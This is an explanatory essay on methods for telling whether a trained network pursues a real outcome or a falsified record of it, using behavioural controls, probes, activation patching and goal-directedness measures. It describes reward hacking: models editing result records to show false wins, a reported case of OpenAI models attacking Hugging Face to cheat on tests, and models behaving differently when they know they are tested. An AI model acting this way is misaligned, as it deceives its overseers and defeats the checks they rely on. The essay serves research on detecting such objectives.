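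| It wants this file to show a win | may continue | continues | tries another way |

Each control should change only one thing from the original set-up, because a model that has read the rules may stop editing the record for that reason alone. Even so, the last two columns can't fully distinguish an objective about the official result from a general habit of exploiting whatever earns reward. Training can also produce an objective aimed at the record, so evidence that the edits began during training doesn't show that they are harmless.

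Any attempt to edit the record must take place on an isolated copy of the system. Rogero describes how OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face and several other victims in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests they had been assigned.

### Mistakes that look like objectives

Some behaviour has a simpler explanation than any of these. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the 2017 gridworlds into text and gave them to four language models without explaining the goal. On the tomato task, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 points of visible reward but 3.41 of hidden performance, as one would expect if it used the bucket.

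On another grid, a good agent should not resist being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden safety score, but its reasoning showed that this was only because it mistook the switch-off tile for something to collect and walked straight into it.

Çağatan and Zhao also told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in the boat race, and its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. Its earlier behaviour seems more likely to have been confusion than the exploit they describe, because its visible reward had been −19.94 out of a possible 50 or so, and a model that was exploiting the reward should have collected more.

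In Metoyer (2026), *Satisfied, Not Solving*, agents had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, and they also earned reward for relieving internal "needs" that grew over time. When Metoyer gave them an action that reset these needs directly, only 2 of 80 training runs solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The agents had failed to learn the task, although the result looks like a preference for the signal over the task. On every layout checked, the best way to earn reward still involved reaching the goal, and the trained agents' actions were close to random. In one setting they used the reset less often than random choice would. A penalty of 0.1 points per reset was enough for all 20 runs in one set-up to solve the task.

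The developer should run a similar check when a model never edits the file. The model may not know how, so the developer should ask it openly to make the same edit on a practice copy. If it can't, the absence of tampering is only weak evidence about its objective.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the model can make the edit, and it chooses the real win over the false one in 300 independent trials. If it chose the false win with probability p each time, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5% gives

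p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

So at 95% confidence, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean around 100 false wins in 10,000 games. For other numbers of trials, a good approximation to this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials:

| Independent trials without a false win | Highest rate still allowed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

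Running a deterministic network 300 times on the same board counts as one trial. If the developer uses 30 boards and the model gives the same answer every time a board is repeated, there are at most 30 independent trials, and the limit is 9.5%.

The limit also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as those in the test, so trials with one kind of false record provide no evidence about other kinds. Leike and colleagues argue more generally that tests can reveal a problem but can't prove there isn't one. And if a model can tell when it is being tested, more trials of the same kind will only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests.

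## Looking inside the network for the variable it pursues

If a model may behave differently in tests, a developer can also examine how it makes its choices. For each input, a network computes numbers called *activations*, layer by layer, until it produces an output. The weights stay the same after training, but the activations change with each position.

A *probe* is a small model that predicts a variable from a network's activations. To build one for the centre square in tic-tac-toe, the developer runs the network on many games, saves the activations at one layer, labels each set with what the centre square held, and trains the probe to predict the label. A linear probe only takes weighted sums, so it can't do much computing of its own. A nonlinear probe can detect variables that a linear one misses, but it may compute the answer itself from other information in the activations.

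An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, the developer has to change the activations while the network runs and watch the output, much as the technician did with the board's bits. If the centre holds an X and the developer edits the activations so that the probe reads "empty", a network that uses this variable should start to treat the centre as a possible move.

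### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known use of both methods involves Othello, a game on an eight-by-eight board in which players flip the opposing discs they trap between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square on which players can place a disc. The training data included neither the board nor the rules.

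One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed all games that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, from the training data.

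They then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates at any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is an important control, because it shows how well a probe can do when the network has learned nothing.

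To edit the internal board, Li and colleagues changed the activations x in small steps:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's error measured against the board the researchers wanted it to read, and α is the step size. They changed one square at a time and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting every missing or illegal move as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. So the network used the internal board to choose its moves.

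The linear probes had done poorly because of how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, and the best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. Editing also became simpler, because adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations was enough to flip a disc, with an average of 0.10 errors.

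*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe works even on an Othello-GPT with one layer. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the later research as showing that the network first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. This summary oversimplifies the endgame. Nanda and colleagues found positions from about move 30 onward in which the network had the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and such positions became more common as the board filled up. Edits to the network's board still worked in endgames, so the network probably uses the board together with some shortcuts.

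### Board, move list or input

Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves, so its internal "board" might be a summary of that list. But when Li and colleagues edited the internal board into 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the model's predictions still matched the edited boards, with an average of 0.06 errors. No list of legal moves leads to those positions, so the later layers must have been using something much more like an arrangement of discs.

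When Li and colleagues flipped a disc at a single layer of the network, the next layer could flip it back because information about the original move list was still available, so they had to repeat the edit at several layers to make it last.

"Empty" is harder to interpret because, apart from the four central squares, a square in Othello is empty exactly when nobody has played there. Nanda and colleagues found that the direction for "empty" in the activations is nearly the opposite of what the first layer adds when a move appears in the list. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the predictions changed accordingly. But the edit would have the same effect if the direction meant "not in the list of moves", so it can't distinguish the two meanings.

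A better test uses different lists of moves that lead to the same position. Tic-tac-toe has 549,946 possible lists, counting unfinished games, but only 5,478 positions. The developer could take two such lists and swap the activations that supposedly hold the position. The network's output should stay the same if those activations hold only the position, but may change if they also hold the order of the moves.

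Even that wouldn't distinguish the game from its record. If a clerk types the wrong move, Othello-GPT's internal board will match the typed list rather than the game people played, because the model has no other information.

Geiger and colleagues list criteria that help make this precise. For part of a network to represent something, it should carry information about that thing, the network should use the information, and it should be possible for the representation to be wrong. They also suggest that a tendency to correct mistakes might help explain why something counts as an error. The developer could show a tic-tac-toe network a doctored screen on which X has won, and then the true list of moves. If a variable for "X has won" switches on and then off while the screen stays the same, it is more likely to represent the position than the screen. If it stays on, it may represent the screen,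 or the network may have failed to use the list.

### Looking ahead

A network can represent a board without pursuing any result on it. The Othello-GPT trained on random games learned to predict any legal move, good or terrible, so its training did not favor winning. It is less clear whether the version trained on championship games pursues a win. Li and colleagues edited one square at a time to see which squares affected each version's top prediction. The random-game version depended mainly on the squares that made the move legal, while the championship version also depended on many others. The championship version had evidently learned something about strategy, but it learned by predicting expert moves, and a good predictor should also reproduce the experts' mistakes.

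It would be stronger evidence of pursuit if a network computed where its moves lead and used the result to choose between them. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for this in Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). Leela normally combines a network with an external search, as AlphaZero does, but they studied the network alone. The network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

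The researchers began with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker network didn't. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board with a different best move. They then copied activations from the network's run on the altered board into its run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. This method is called *activation patching*.

The square where the player's second move would land (the third move overall, counting the opponent's reply) had an unusually large influence on the choice of first move. Patching that square at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square in each puzzle reduced them by only 0.55 on average. Jenner and colleagues also found a single connection that often carried information from the square of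 the second move back to the square of the first. A probe could predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

This is good evidence that the network sometimes looks ahead, but the researchers chose puzzles that made look-ahead likely. In 83% of them, the first move and the opponent's reply land on the same square, often because the player sacrifices a piece. The results were weaker in the other puzzles. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and concludes that learned preferences can override look-ahead. A network can therefore compute a good plan and still choose something else.

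Researchers have also found planning in other kinds of network, including agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes (Bush et al., 2025).

None of this identifies the result Leela plans for, which could be checkmate, a position it has learned to associate with a high score, or a recorded win. The experiments also left out the game's history and always supplied a correct current board. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) explains that Leela originally receives earlier boards as well, but that researchers studied a version adapted to see only the current one.

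### Mappings that find too much

An intervention can also mislead, because researchers have to decide which activations stand for which variable. They commonly do this by training a mapping that translates the activations into new variables. They swap one of these variables between two inputs, translate back, and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts.

This check is almost worthless if there is no limit on the mapping. Sutter and colleagues proved that such mappings can fit any network to any algorithm, assuming, among other things, that every layer keeps all the information about the input and can still produce every output. Roughly speaking, the mapping can then identify the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and choose activations that produce that answer, so the mapping itself performs the computation that the researcher attributes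 to the network.

Their experiments show that this is a practical problem. On a task about which of two people receives an object, they fitted an algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights. They also fitted it to small trained models that couldn't do the task.

One reply is to allow only linear mappings, so that more of the computation has to happen in the network itself. In the same experiments, linear mappings fitted well only after a model had learned the task. Another reply is to test the mapping on new material. The unrestricted mapping failed when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing. Geiger and colleagues similarly define implementation relative to a suitable class of translations, but someone still has to decide which class is suitable.

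Linear mappings can also find false variables. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe one that combines two unrelated directions in the activations. One direction separates the inputs by some feature, and the other changes the output. If the inputs are far enough apart, a linear mapping can connect the two directions, so that swapping the feature appears to control the output. In one example, the mapping made the subject's gender control whether the next verb was singular or plural, though English has no such rule and the model had not learned one.

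In a more plausible example, the mapping seemed to find where Llama-3.1-8B stores the carried 1 when adding two-digit numbers. But deleting that part of the activations only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model may have compensated for the loss, but this is still strong evidence that it didn't need the supposed variable.

The same mistake could lead a developer to attribute to a tic-tac-toe network an objective it doesn't have. Suppose one direction in the network's activations tracks whether the screen displays a win, and a different direction changes its choice of move. A mapping that combines the two directions would make the screen appear to control the move, even if the network ignores the screen. The developer should therefore also delete the supposed screen variable and check whether the network's choices change in games where the screen is wrong.

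*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that a network and an algorithm can agree under every matching intervention even if that agreement doesn't show where in the network each variable is. A developer who claims that one part holds the position and another holds the screen has to specify those parts as well as show the agreement.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Another approach is to measure how well a goal explains what a system does. MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define a decision as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict the decision well by assuming it optimises that function. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, illustrate the definition with a mouse in a maze. The goal of reaching the cheese predicts the mouse's behaviour perfectly if it always takes the best route there, and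 not at all if it wanders at random.

A simplified version of the measure works like this in tic-tac-toe. Suppose there are five empty squares, and one of them wins. The player chooses that square 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. Compared with guessing at random, the goal of winning improves the prediction by

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 × log₂(0.025 / 0.2) ≈ 1.65 bits

In an ordinary game, the goal of setting the result byte to 1 gets the same score, because it favours the same square. If the developer alters the program so that only a different square sets the byte, and the player behaves as before, the goal about the position still scores 1.65 bits, while the goal about the byte scores 0 because it predicts the player's move no better than guessing. The measure therefore makes a behavioural test more precise, but it can only distinguish the two goals when they favour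 different squares.

One of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections is that if the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random is also behaving optimally. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards a utility it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that what counts as affecting a utility depends on how someone models the situation.

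Their objection about detail is more serious here. A mouse's behavior may not show whether it wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or cheese before nightfall. Similarly, "X wins" and "X wins and the file records it" predict the same moves until a win goes unrecorded. They also point out that the measure was designed for one agent in an otherwise passive environment, and that the calculations quickly become unmanageable when agents reason about each other. That matters less for a tic-tac-toe player facing a fixed program, which the developer can treat as part of the environment.

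Some researchers argue that it is hard to identify a network's goal even by looking inside it, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks. A separate classifier that saw only the networks' weights couldn't tell which task each had learned. This is weak evidence about game-playing networks, because the networks tested only sorted points into groups and took no actions, and the classifier never saw their activations.

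They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property, and that a measure of it only shows how well a model of goals fits a system. But once a developer has defined the position and the byte, there is a fact about which one better predicts the player's choices when the two disagree.

### A language model in a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. It did worse on larger grids and grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

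The model was also distracted by keys when a grid contained a key but no door. It picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its inefficient steps were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This behaviour could look like a second objective, but a habit from training would explain it equally well.

A nonlinear probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly from the activations, while a linear probe never exceeded 40%. The nonlinear probe usually placed the model and its destination near the right squares, but not exactly on them. Given what happened with Othello-GPT, the linear probe may have failed because the researchers chose the wrong labels. They recommend trying other ways to describe the grid.

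The researchers then compared the model's steps with the best route on the grid the probe had decoded. On average, 58% of the steps that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from a poor internal map rather than a failure to pursue the destination. Some matches would happen by chance, though, because two of the four directions are often equally good. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's steps slightly better than the decoded grid did.

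The probes also detected signs of a plan. A probe could predict the model's next step 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned in writing and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60% after the reasoning, so a developer who looks for the position only when the model chooses its step might miss it.

The interventions were less successful. Patching changed the model's choices only when Arghal and colleagues patched every layer at once, either at the grid text or just before the answer. They call the causal link between the internal map and the behaviour an open problem.

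### Comparing the game with its record

None of these experiments compares a game variable with a record of it. Othello-GPT's list of moves, Leela's board and GPT-OSS-20B's grid were always correct, and each network had no other information about the current game.

A suitable experiment would give a tic-tac-toe network both the accepted moves and a screen that is sometimes wrong. The developer would need separate probes for "X has won" and "the screen shows a win". If the screen is right in 99% of the games used to train the probes, a probe that detects only what the screen shows will also be 99% accurate about whether X has won. The developer should make the four true/false combinations of these statements equally common, so that a probe for one is only 50% accurate about the other.

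The network also has to face the choice used in the behavioural tests, here between an unrecorded win in the top right and a false win on the screen in the bottom left. If the network predicts these results internally, the developer can edit one prediction at a time:

| Edit | Network pursuing the position | Network pursuing the screen |
|---|---|---|
| None | top right | bottom left |
| Top right no longer completes a line | may choose another square | bottom left |
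| Bottom left no longer changes the screen | top right | may choose another square |

As with an encoding, the developer should choose a simple mapping beforehand. The developer should also test it on kinds of screen fault that were not used to find it. Running the same procedure on an untrained network would show whether the result comes from the mapping itself rather than from anything the network learned.

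It would also help to test the method on two networks whose objectives are already fairly clear. The developer could train one on many doctored games with a reward for real wins, and the other on the same games with a reward for displayed wins. If the method can't distinguish these two, its results won't be useful for a third network that trained only on games where the screen was right.

If the method passes that check but neither edit affects the third network, that network may be choosing squares without predicting a result. Or it may spread its predictions over many layers, in which case small edits would fail, as they did in GPT-OSS-20B.
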